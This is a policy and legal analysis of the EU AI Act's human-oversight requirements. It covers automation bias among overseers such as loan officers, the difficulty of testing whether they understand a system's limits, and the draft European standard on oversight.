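# Testing whether human overseers of AI understand its limits and resist automation bias

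## What the law asks of human overseers

At a retail bank, an AI system scores consumer loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer reviews the recommendations and either follows or overrides them. This makes the loan officer an overseer, the person an organisation appoints to monitor an AI system and to disregard, override or stop it where necessary.

Legislators rely on overseers to catch the errors of AI systems, and some have begun to regulate overseers' states of mind. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024. It says that overseers of certain systems should be able to understand what the system cannot do and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Nobody can observe either quality directly. An inspector at a bank can read a loan officer's training certificate and count the officer's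 overrides, but has to infer understanding and awareness from such evidence. How reliable that inference is depends partly on what the law requires, and of whom.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The rules on overseers are among the Act's strictest product rules, which apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs a third-party check. Medical devices are the usual example. The second is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. The loan officer's system is high-risk for this second reason. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives the example of a system that scores a person's creditworthiness to support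 a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, so a system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human decision.

The law divides the duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. In the running example, a software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own scoring system would be both.

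### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 binds the provider, and its first paragraph requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, contains no definition of "effectively". The closest thing to a criterion is the second paragraph's aim that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a loan officer, those risks are mostly wrongful or discriminatory refusals.

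Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some into the product, such as a screen that shows the applicant's payslips next to the score. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second officer reviews every refusal.

The fourth paragraph requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Point (a) is to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Point (b) is to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as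 the loan officer's does. The other three points are to interpret the output correctly, to decide not to use it or to override it, and to stop the system safely.

Several of these words matter for testing compliance. "Relevant" narrows what the overseer needs to understand. The loan officer does not need to know how the scoring model works inside, but probably needs to know if it performs badly on self-employed applicants. "Remain" suggests lasting awareness, so being aware on the day of a training course may not be enough.

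The word "enabled" shapes the duty more than any other. Read literally, it means the provider must make understanding and awareness possible, so the provider could comply even if a particular loan officer received every explanation and warning and ignored them all. But if nearly all of a system's overseers misunderstand its weak points, it is hard to argue that the provider enabled them to understand. Evidence about overseers' understanding and awareness is therefore indirect evidence about the provider's compliance, and it is stronger for a group than for an individual.

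The Act does set a specific procedure for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition at a distance. When one of these systems identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. An auditor could count those confirmations. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act has no equivalent requirement for credit decisions.

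### Automation bias and its two forms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when other available information or one's own judgement should have prevailed. It takes two classic forms. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a loan officer refuses an application because the system recommends refusal over an unpaid debt, even though the file contains proof that the customer paid it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an applicant might enter an annual salary in the box for monthly income. The system raises no alert, and the loan officer approves the loan, though they would have spotted the mistake on a paper form.

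The visible result of a commission error is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Over-reliance also has other causes. A loan officer may accept a bad recommendation because they are in a hurry or don't know the lending rules, without being especially deferential to the AI.

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. As cockpits filled with automated monitoring and alerting in the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists asked how this affected the crew's own vigilance. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues named the bias in the 1990s and distinguished its two errors. A crew may shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire alert, although the other instruments read normal, or it may overlook a failing system because no alert sounded. Researchers later applied the concept to medicine, the military, personnel selection and public administration.

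Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace the Act's use of the term "automation bias" to the Commission's first draft of April 2021 and find very little in the legislative history to explain it. A European Parliament opinion had referred to experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgement, but the final Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) contain no such passage. As far as the scholars know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act.

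They also consider the statutory definition a simplification of decades of research. The Act's wording covers "automatically relying" as well as over-relying, so a loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading it seems to fall within the definition even if every recommendation is right. A test that measures only how often overseers accept errors would not detect this behavior.

### Article 26: whom the deployer must appoint

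The bank's main duty is in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The paragraph does not mention automation bias or require deployers to check what the overseer understands. It is connected to Article 14 by the instructions for use, in which the provider explains the system's purpose and proper use to the deployer. Deployers must take measures to follow those instructions, but they remain free to organise their own staff and resources to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the software company's instructions require a second review of refusals, the bank must arrange one.

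Deployers must monitor how a high-risk AI system operates, but banks and other financial institutions fulfil this duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. They also keep the system's automatic logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under that law, while other deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(2) still applies to banks, so a bank needs a competent, trained and properly supported loan officer to oversee the system.

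Laux and Ruschemeier object to this division of labour. Any automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff, yet only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of it. According to the research they review, the bias comes partly from design, which the provider controls, and partly from individual, motivational and organisational factors, which it does not. A software company can put a warning on the screen, for example, but it can't do much about a branch manager who expects sixty finished files a day.

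The objection is sound as a reading of Article 14, though Article 26(2) may close some of the gap. "Training" can include training about automation bias, and a bank that allows ninety seconds per file has arguably withheld "the necessary support". The text doesn't settle the point, but the amended Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, so an official reading should follow.

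### Article 4: AI literacy after the 2026 amendments

Article 4 applies more widely, to providers and deployers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not. In its original form, which applied from 2 February 2025, it required them to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

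The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the Act, replaced that sentence. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", still taking into account people's knowledge, experience and training and the context of use. They do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The recitals cite the burden of the earlier duty, particularly on smaller enterprises, and feedback that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation.

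Losing the old wording of Article 4 matters less for testing than it appears to, because the European Commission had already advised, in a set of questions and answers, that the article did not oblige anyone to measure employees' knowledge of AI. But "a sufficient level" at least implied a threshold that someone could try to define, and the new text removes it. A bank can now satisfy Article 4 by showing what it did for the loan officer, regardless of what the loan officer learned. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2), so any argument that the law requires a certain standard of understanding has to rest on them.

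### Conformity assessment and harmonised standards

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 14 is in that section and Article 26 is in the next, so the assessment covers the software company's design and documents but not the bank's choice of staff.

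Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. For credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control", in which the provider does the assessment itself, without a notified body (an independent organisation designated to check products against EU law). Notified bodies do have a role for some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices where sector law already requires them. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the remaining Annex III uses. Unless it does, the software company will be the first to judge whether the loan officer's system enables awareness of automation bias, and a public authority will look at the question only afterwards, through market surveillance.

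Harmonised standards are meant to give such self-assessments some substance. They are technical documents that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, anyone who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who takes another approach has to justify it without that presumption.

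In practice, Article 14(4)(b) is therefore likely to require whatever a standard accepts as proof that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and human-AI interaction. The European standard meant to cover human oversight is still a draft.

### Dates of application

The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for amending the Act. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The earlier date for credit assessment was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review noted when the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The revised Article 4 already applies, so AI literacy is the only one of the three duties that the loan officer's bank has to meet for now.

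Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If the software company put its scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities instead have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030.

The Commission can limit how far specific requirements, including Article 14, apply to an Annex I product where sector law gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the rules for this by 2 August 2027. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, and corresponding requirements will come through the EU's machinery regulation.

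### Similar duties elsewhere

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision still counts as solely automated if a human merely rubber-stamps the output. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports AI policy researcher Cornelia Kutterer's advice that organisations can take cues from the GDPR, which already requires a "meaningful" level of human involvement. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Courts and regulators have begun to rule on what "meaningful" requires.

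In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum lists adequate human training and assessment among the minimum practices for high-impact AI, roughly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It applies to federal agencies and not to private banks, but it includes assessing operators as well as training them, which Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not explicitly require.

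## Turning legal words into things that can be measured

Awareness and understanding are what psychologists call constructs, qualities that nobody can see directly and that must be inferred from a person's answers or behaviour. Testing for a construct requires first operationalising it, which means defining it by a procedure that measures it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, count automation bias and the understanding of AI limitations among the constructs that are hard to operationalise. One reason is that several procedures fit the wording of Article 14, and the same loan officer can pass one and fail another.

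### Four readings of "remain aware"

The phrase has at least four possible meanings, which concern notice, self-knowledge, behaviour and outcome.

Notice is the easiest to check. It means that somebody told the overseer about automation bias, which an attendance sheet or a warning on the login screen proves. Langer and colleagues give a sample checklist item for this, which an auditor ticks if the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI output. A loan officer who clicked through the warning on their first day satisfies the item, even if they can't say a week later what the warning was about.

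Under the self-knowledge reading, the overseer has to know what automation bias is and accept that it affects their own decisions. A loan officer who defines the term correctly in a quiz but says it is mostly a problem for trainees has received and remembered the notice but does not apply it to themselves. A tester could detect this by asking the officer to predict how many of ten wrong recommendations they would catch, then showing them ten and comparing the prediction with the number they caught.

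The behaviour reading requires the overseer to actually over-rely less on the AI. Awareness does not guarantee this, since a loan officer may sincerely admit to leaning on the score and still accept a wrong one when rushing to finish the day's files. A fall in over-reliance does not prove awareness either. Laux and Ruschemeier note that changes in workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. For example, if the bank halves the daily quota, over-reliance may fall even though nobody has mentioned automation bias to the staff.

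Under the outcome reading, the bank's decisions have to improve, and reducing over-reliance does not ensure that. Suppose the AI gives a wrong recommendation on 10 of 100 applications. Before training, the loan officer accepts 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and overrides 2 of the 90 right ones, making 10 wrong decisions. After training, the officer is suspicious of every recommendation, accepting only 4 of the wrong ones but overriding 20 of the right ones. Over-reliance has halved, but wrong decisions have risen from 10 to 24.

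Laux and Ruschemeier foresee this kind of overcorrection. They suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias might reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as decision-making power does not shift to the machine. On that view, the suspicious officer is serving the purpose of point (b). But under Article 14(2) the aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and it is hard to see how refusing twenty sound applicants does that.

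Recent work tends to judge oversight by its outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, judges it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework distinguishes three ways of doing this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human must also leave good outputs alone, so that human and AI together outperform either alone. A tester who judges oversight by outcomes has to specify which of these the bank must achieve, because an officer who catches some errors may still do worse than the software alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions,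 has also warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

### Three levels of understanding limitations

Point (a) of Article 14(4), on understanding the system's limitations, can also be read in several ways. Suppose the software company states in its instructions that the scoring model is less accurate for self-employed applicants.

The lowest level is recall. The loan officer can repeat the sentence, or pick it out of four options.

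The next is prediction, where the officer can tell which new cases the system is likely to get wrong. For example, a nurse with a permanent contract might earn a third of her income from freelance work. The instructions don't mention mixed incomes, but the weakness probably extends to her. An officer who has only memorised the sentence may file her under "employed" and trust the score. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for a tool that monitors AI outputs for unfairness. At minimum, the tool makes users realise that something needs checking, and at best, experienced users can predict where the system will produce unfair outputs. The researchers hope for these benefits and want them tested, but have not shown that users achieve them.

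The highest level is acting on the prediction. The officer does not reach this level if they correctly suspect that the nurse's score is unreliable but accept it anyway because requesting her tax returns would take two days and the branch is behind on its targets.

An overseer who understands a system's limits may still fail to act on them. Gaube and colleagues separate the steps in between: the relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then still needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. If the bank's screen merges all income into a single figure, the officer can't see the nurse's freelance work and so can't apply any understanding of the limitation. Correct action doesn't prove understanding either. An officer who orders a second review of every loan above €20,000 will catch some errors about the self-employed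 by accident. Pairs of files that differ only in employment status would be more informative, since an officer who understands the limitation should check one of them more carefully than the other.

The wording of point (a) favours the higher levels because it joins understanding to being able to "duly monitor" the system, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies". Detecting an anomaly takes more than remembering what the manual says, so a test of recall alone covers only part of what the provision describes.

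### Automation bias as a matter of attention

The size of the gap between notice and behaviour depends on what causes automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives the most influential account. It reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically while other tasks also need attention, whereas automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

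The bank's scoring system is right nearly all the time and the loan officer has calls to return, so the officer might rationally spend less time on the payslips. If nothing bad happens, the officer may open fewer attachments over the following months, a habit that Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". When the system makes a mistake, the officer then doesn't have the information that would expose it. Some people do open the attachment and still fail to take in what it contains.

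According to the review, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it. If that holds for loan officers, the notice reading of Article 14 is almost unrelated to the behaviour reading. But the finding may be too sweeping. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports experiments in which a warning helped non-experts on a simulated medical task, and there is also evidence that people get better at spotting errors when their training exposes them to some. Whether a particular warning works therefore has to be tested.

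The attention account also affects when to test. An officer's attention varies over the day much more than their knowledge of automation bias does. A quiz after a training session measures knowledge, but the word "remain" seems to concern attention. Observing real work is slow, though. If the system makes one mistake in 200 files and the officer handles 40 files a day, an observer will wait five days on average for a single chance to see the bias.

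### Whether a warning is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier think it would be wrong to treat point (b) as a duty to notify, but they expect many providers to do so. The first paragraph of Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard for human oversight, and they argue that this standard is meaningless if nobody has to assess whether a measure made overseers aware. They conclude that the Article requires measures that reduce the likelihood of automation bias, and that its occurrence could be evidence of a breach. A breach exposes the provider to a substantial fine.

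The opposing reading relies on the word "enabled", which, taken literally, lets the loan officer decide whether to heed a warning. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" weakens the duty further. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, infer from this phrase that not every measure in the fourth paragraph has to be fully implemented in every high-risk system. Even the first paragraph, on which Laux and Ruschemeier rely, requires only a system that people "can" effectively oversee.

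Still, the fourth paragraph exists to implement the first, and a warning that has no effect on overseers does not enable them to do anything. The more persuasive reading lies between the two: the provider should be able to show that its measures work for typical overseers under foreseeable working conditions. This requires some evidence about behaviour but no guarantee about individuals. A provider that displayed a warning and never checked whether it had any effect would not meet this standard.

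Working conditions complicate the proof. The causes of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier collect from the psychological literature include fatigue, workload, training and accountability for outcomes, which the bank largely controls, and interface design, which the software company controls. Since the awareness duty names only the provider, Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

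Because of this split, a high rate of over-reliance at one bank does not show who is at fault. Testing the same software at two workloads would help. If officers accept wrong scores even with ample time, the problem is probably the interface, but if they do so only when rushed, the bank is probably at fault. In either case, individual overseers may be unable to catch some errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), an experiment with physicians, suggests that malfunctions can be hard for them to detect. It proposes, as a possibility, sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients.

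### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to sort the possible causes of a failure. They take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, ask what a person needs in order to do that, and arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference. The loan officer's override has to stop the refusal letter from going out.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
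- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to mitigate the risk. An officer who earns commission on each loan may not want to question a mistaken approval.

An overseer who meets all four conditions, each to a degree that suffices for the context, is effective, and one who falls short on any of them is not. In this account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

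Most of Article 14(4) fits the scheme well. Understanding the system and interpreting its output fall under epistemic access, while the ability to override and stop the system falls under causal power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias as a threat to three conditions: epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also find the provision on it oddly specific compared with the provisions around it, given how many other biases affect overseers. Almost nothing in the Act corresponds to intentions.

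Four loan officers might accept an AI's wrongful refusal of the same loan for different reasons. One needs a manager's code to override it and can't get the code that day. Another never saw the payslip, a third is in the tenth hour of a shift, and the fourth doesn't want to write the report required to justify an override. The log has the same entry for all four. Only the officer who missed the payslip, and perhaps the tired one, might be showing automation bias, and a course about the bias would not help the officer who lacks the code.

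An auditor can use the scheme to decide what to examine, but not how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" undefined because an assembly robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, and they do not try to set a threshold for any particular context.

### Construct validity and the Implicit Association Test

Suppose a testing company sells the bank a twenty-minute "automation bias awareness test". The bank needs to know whether the scores reflect awareness or something else, such as reading speed or skill at guessing what examiners want. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The bank can check whether the scores predict the behaviour they ought to predict, and can compare them with other measures of awareness.

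Laux and Ruschemeier point to the Implicit Association Test (IAT) as a precedent for standardised tests of bias. Participants sort words and faces as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, for example, Black faces share a key with pleasant words, and in another with unpleasant words. The difference in speed between the rounds gives a score that is supposed to reveal an unconscious association. The precedent is not encouraging, because psychologists have used the test for more than two decades and still disagree about what the score means.

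Defenders of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) can cite *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald and colleagues, 2009), which combined 184 samples with 14,900 participants and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological reactions. Asking people about their attitudes gave a higher average correlation, 0.361, though the results varied more and self-reports were less reliable on socially sensitive topics. The IAT was the better predictor of behaviour between Black and white people.

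A correlation of 0.274 is real but small. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people who score in the upper half on such a test will also be in the upper half for the behaviour, compared with 50 by chance. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, the critics' reanalysis of two influential studies, found that IAT scores barely reduced prediction errors and did not permit predictions about individuals. Supporters and sceptics of implicit measures published a joint project in 2025, but Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the project included no critic trained in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

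A weak test can still be useful for comparing groups. If 400 loan officers use one screen design and 400 use another, a modest difference in average scores may show which design is better, which is roughly the kind of evidence a provider needs under Article 14. The bank has a harder problem because it wants to know whether a particular officer is fit to oversee the system, and a test with the IAT's predictive power would misjudge many people.

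The IAT's problems are partly theoretical. Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, finds little agreement about what implicit social cognition is, and asks how detailed and precise a construct has to be before a test of it can be valid. The Act's definition of automation bias has the same weakness, since it covers automatic reliance as well as over-reliance. The IAT also measures associations, whereas automation bias is largely a matter of attention, so copying the IAT's format would make little sense. A new test would need separate validation, for instance evidence that officers with high scores accept fewer wrong recommendations in their normal working conditions.

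### When there is no agreed right answer

Even that check assumes somebody knows which recommendations were wrong. Testers judge a decision against the correct answer, called the ground truth, but for many decisions it is missing or disputed. A bank finds out whether the customers it approved repay their loans, but seldom whether those it refused would have repaid.

Fairness is even harder to measure. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) discuss a hiring case that Laux and Ruschemeier take up. An AI system selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. The provider's documentation sets a minimum of 80%, so the shortlist is unfair by the provider's own standard. This threshold corresponds to the American "four-fifths rule", which compares selection rates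 across groups and which many developers use as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law (Raghavan and Kim, 2024).

A human reviewer may still reasonably call the list fair, because it falls short by only one person. With four men on the list, a fourth woman would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%, so in a group this small the 80% rule effectively requires equal numbers. The next woman may lack a licence that the job requires. More generally, *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) points out that selection rates can differ without any biased decision and can also be equal when decisions are biased, for example if a manager meets a quota by interviewing the weaker candidates from a minority group.

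In any case, the provider's figure does not bind the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a reviewer who has to protect applicants' fundamental rights must look to EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. The provider, the employer and a court could therefore each have a different ground truth for the same shortlist. If the reviewer approves it, testers using different ground truths could disagree about whether the approval shows over-reliance on the AI or sound judgement.

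Testers can avoid the problem by using only cases with a clear answer, such as a misread payslip or a debt that the system counted twice. The score is then easier to defend, but it covers inaccuracies and leaves out much of the harm to fundamental rights that Article 14 is meant to prevent. Testers could also have several experts judge each case in advance and drop any they disagree on, though those may well be the cases where a human overseer is most needed.

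## Checklists, training records and draft standards

An auditor can review documents without an agreed right answer for each decision. A certificate proves that a loan officer attended a course on automation bias on 3 March, even if nobody agrees which of the bank's loan refusals were wrong. Documents are also easy to check, and the bank already keeps many of them. But a certificate is weak evidence of what the officer understands or remains aware of.

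### From checklists to trials

Langer and colleagues expect tests of human oversight to range from simple checklists to empirical trials. With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items derived from the law. In a trial, overseers monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice and override wrong outputs and intervene when necessary. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's output, to find out which helps overseers most. The article is a short position paper and reports no results from using these methods.

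One of its sample checklist items is a stop button for intervening in the system's operation, which an auditor can verify by pressing the button. Another is that the overseer "has received adequate training" to understand what the system can and cannot do. A certificate and a set of slides show only that the loan officer received training. An auditor who ticks the box on this evidence assumes that the training was adequate and that it gave the officer that understanding, so ineffective oversight can pass the audit.

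Adding items to the checklist would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues point out that the list could go on forever, since someone could always add another required skill or a limit on shift length. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check, or whether signs of non-compliance should trigger one. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend nearly any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. For example, a bank that allows ninety seconds per file could call this a proportionate review of small loans.

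A trial would show whether officers catch errors in those ninety seconds, but it is expensive. The bank would need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design and interpret it, and reliable conclusions often take several studies. The results may not apply elsewhere, because oversight differs widely between contexts. Someone monitoring an autonomous vehicle has to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone overseeing credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. Results can also go out of date when the software or the staff change, and a small lender could hardly repeat a trial after every update. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a trial only where a checklist gives no clear answer.

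### What an auditor can learn from a file

Documents are more useful for exposing failures than for proving compliance. If the bank has no training record for an officer who has overseen the scoring system for a year, it will struggle to show that it met Article 26(2). Even a complete record is only limited evidence of compliance, because an officer with every certificate may still accept every recommendation.

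Checking dates can reveal less obvious failures. Suppose the loan officer took the course in March, and in June the bank installed a new version of the scoring model with different weak points. The certificate is genuine, but the officer learned about a model the bank no longer uses.

An auditor can also read the training material. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which discusses human oversight without interpreting the law, training should include the system's capabilities and limitations, a sample of cases in which it failed, and instructions for dealing with at least the most common failures. Where a decision has no clear ground truth, overseers should also receive criteria for judging whether it is a good one. An auditor can establish, without testing anybody, that a bank whose slides say only that "AI can make mistakes" falls short of these recommendations.

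Documents can prove quite a lot about safeguards that consist of a procedure. The software company's instructions might require a second officer to review every refusal. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which two people judge the case independently. Parallel review reduces the influence of the first judgement on the second. The bank's workflow settings and access logs would show which kind it uses, but not how carefully either officer read the application.

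VDE, a German electrotechnical association that advises companies on compliance, explains in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to contain an assessment of the human oversight measures. An auditor can ask what evidence the provider used for its assessment. If the provider put a warning about automation bias on the screen and judged it effective because it was visible, the assessment shows only that the officer could have read the warning.

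Written rules can also differ from practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An auditor who read only the rule granting that authority would have found nothing wrong. At the bank, the auditor would do well to ask for the branch's productivity targets and managers' messages about overrides, because the human oversight files are unlikely to include them.

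### The draft European standard

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standard meant to turn Article 14 into detailed requirements, prEN 18229-3. Until early 2026 the committee covered human oversight, logging and transparency in a single draft, but it has since given oversight a separate part. The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the page for it from the British standards body BSI, so its main audience is the software company rather than the bank.

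The contents list in the German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a section headed "Automation bias and human factors", which includes clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" (5.5.1) and "Testing for automation bias" (5.5.2). The separate clause on testing suggests that the standard may require more than a warning, and it fits the reading of Article 14 that a provider should be able to show that its measures work.

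The heading does not make clear who takes the test, what it consists of or whether anyone has to pass it. It is also unclear whether the provider must report a result or only document a procedure. The whole section on automation bias and the beginning of the next one fit on page 21, less space than research on over-reliance usually takes to describe a single experiment.

Several other headings concern overseers' knowledge and working conditions, including clauses on training material for "designated persons", helping them interpret outputs, "Overload and conflict" and instructions for use. The rules for remote biometric identification, on pages 24 to 26, include competency requirements for the people who check the system's matches. No heading mentions competency requirements for other overseers, such as loan officers.

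Those requirements may appear in the clause on instructions for use. When VDE described the planned standard in February 2026, before oversight had its own part, it expected the instructions to specify what competence the deployer's overseers need. If the final text keeps this, the software company will have to list what a loan officer should know, and an auditor can compare the list with the officer's training record. An entry such as "understands that scores for applicants with mixed incomes are less reliable" would be far easier to audit than "has received adequate training".

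The draft can still change. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. BSI's page showed four comments in August, but a related draft on quality management for AI providers met far more opposition. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the related draft drew 1,288 comments during its enquiry and failed to win the required approval, whether counted by national members or weighted by population.

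Once the standards organisations approve a standard, the European Commission has to assess it before citing it in the Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it would check whether each AI standard offers the protection the Act requires and complies with its request to the standards bodies. If a standard does both, the Commission has no power to interfere with the technical content. It could therefore reject a weak test for automation bias only by finding that the standard falls short of Article 14. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

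The Commission plans to assess the standards using its own staff, who have technical expertise in AI and experience of standardisation. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Langer and colleagues argue that standards on matters such as automation bias also call for expertise in psychology and empirical research. For example, a software engineer who can judge whether a stop button works may not notice that a questionnaire meant to measure automation bias actually measures reading comprehension.

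### Access to the drafts

Readers must pay DIN at least €105.20 for the draft that contains the clause on testing. Work in progress is even harder to follow because, according to ETUC, all ongoing standardisation projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, has objected to this secrecy. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21 and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on the experts' affiliations. The organisation also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

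It argues that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so they should be developed according to the EU's principles of openness. It calls for the standards bodies to publish minutes and working documents, and for consultants to disclose which clients they represent. It also alleges that a few large companies dominate the work. If so, companies that will have to test for automation bias may be helping to decide how demanding the test is. Their experts may well know the most about the systems, but outsiders can't judge their influence without knowing who they work for.

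The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that its own role is to monitor the process and review the result. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

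Openness matters because the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of argument. Once the Commission has cited the standard, if a rejected loan applicant believes the officer merely followed the AI, the provider can point to its compliance with clause 5.5.2. The minutes might show why the drafters chose a particular test, whether they considered a stricter one and what evidence they had.

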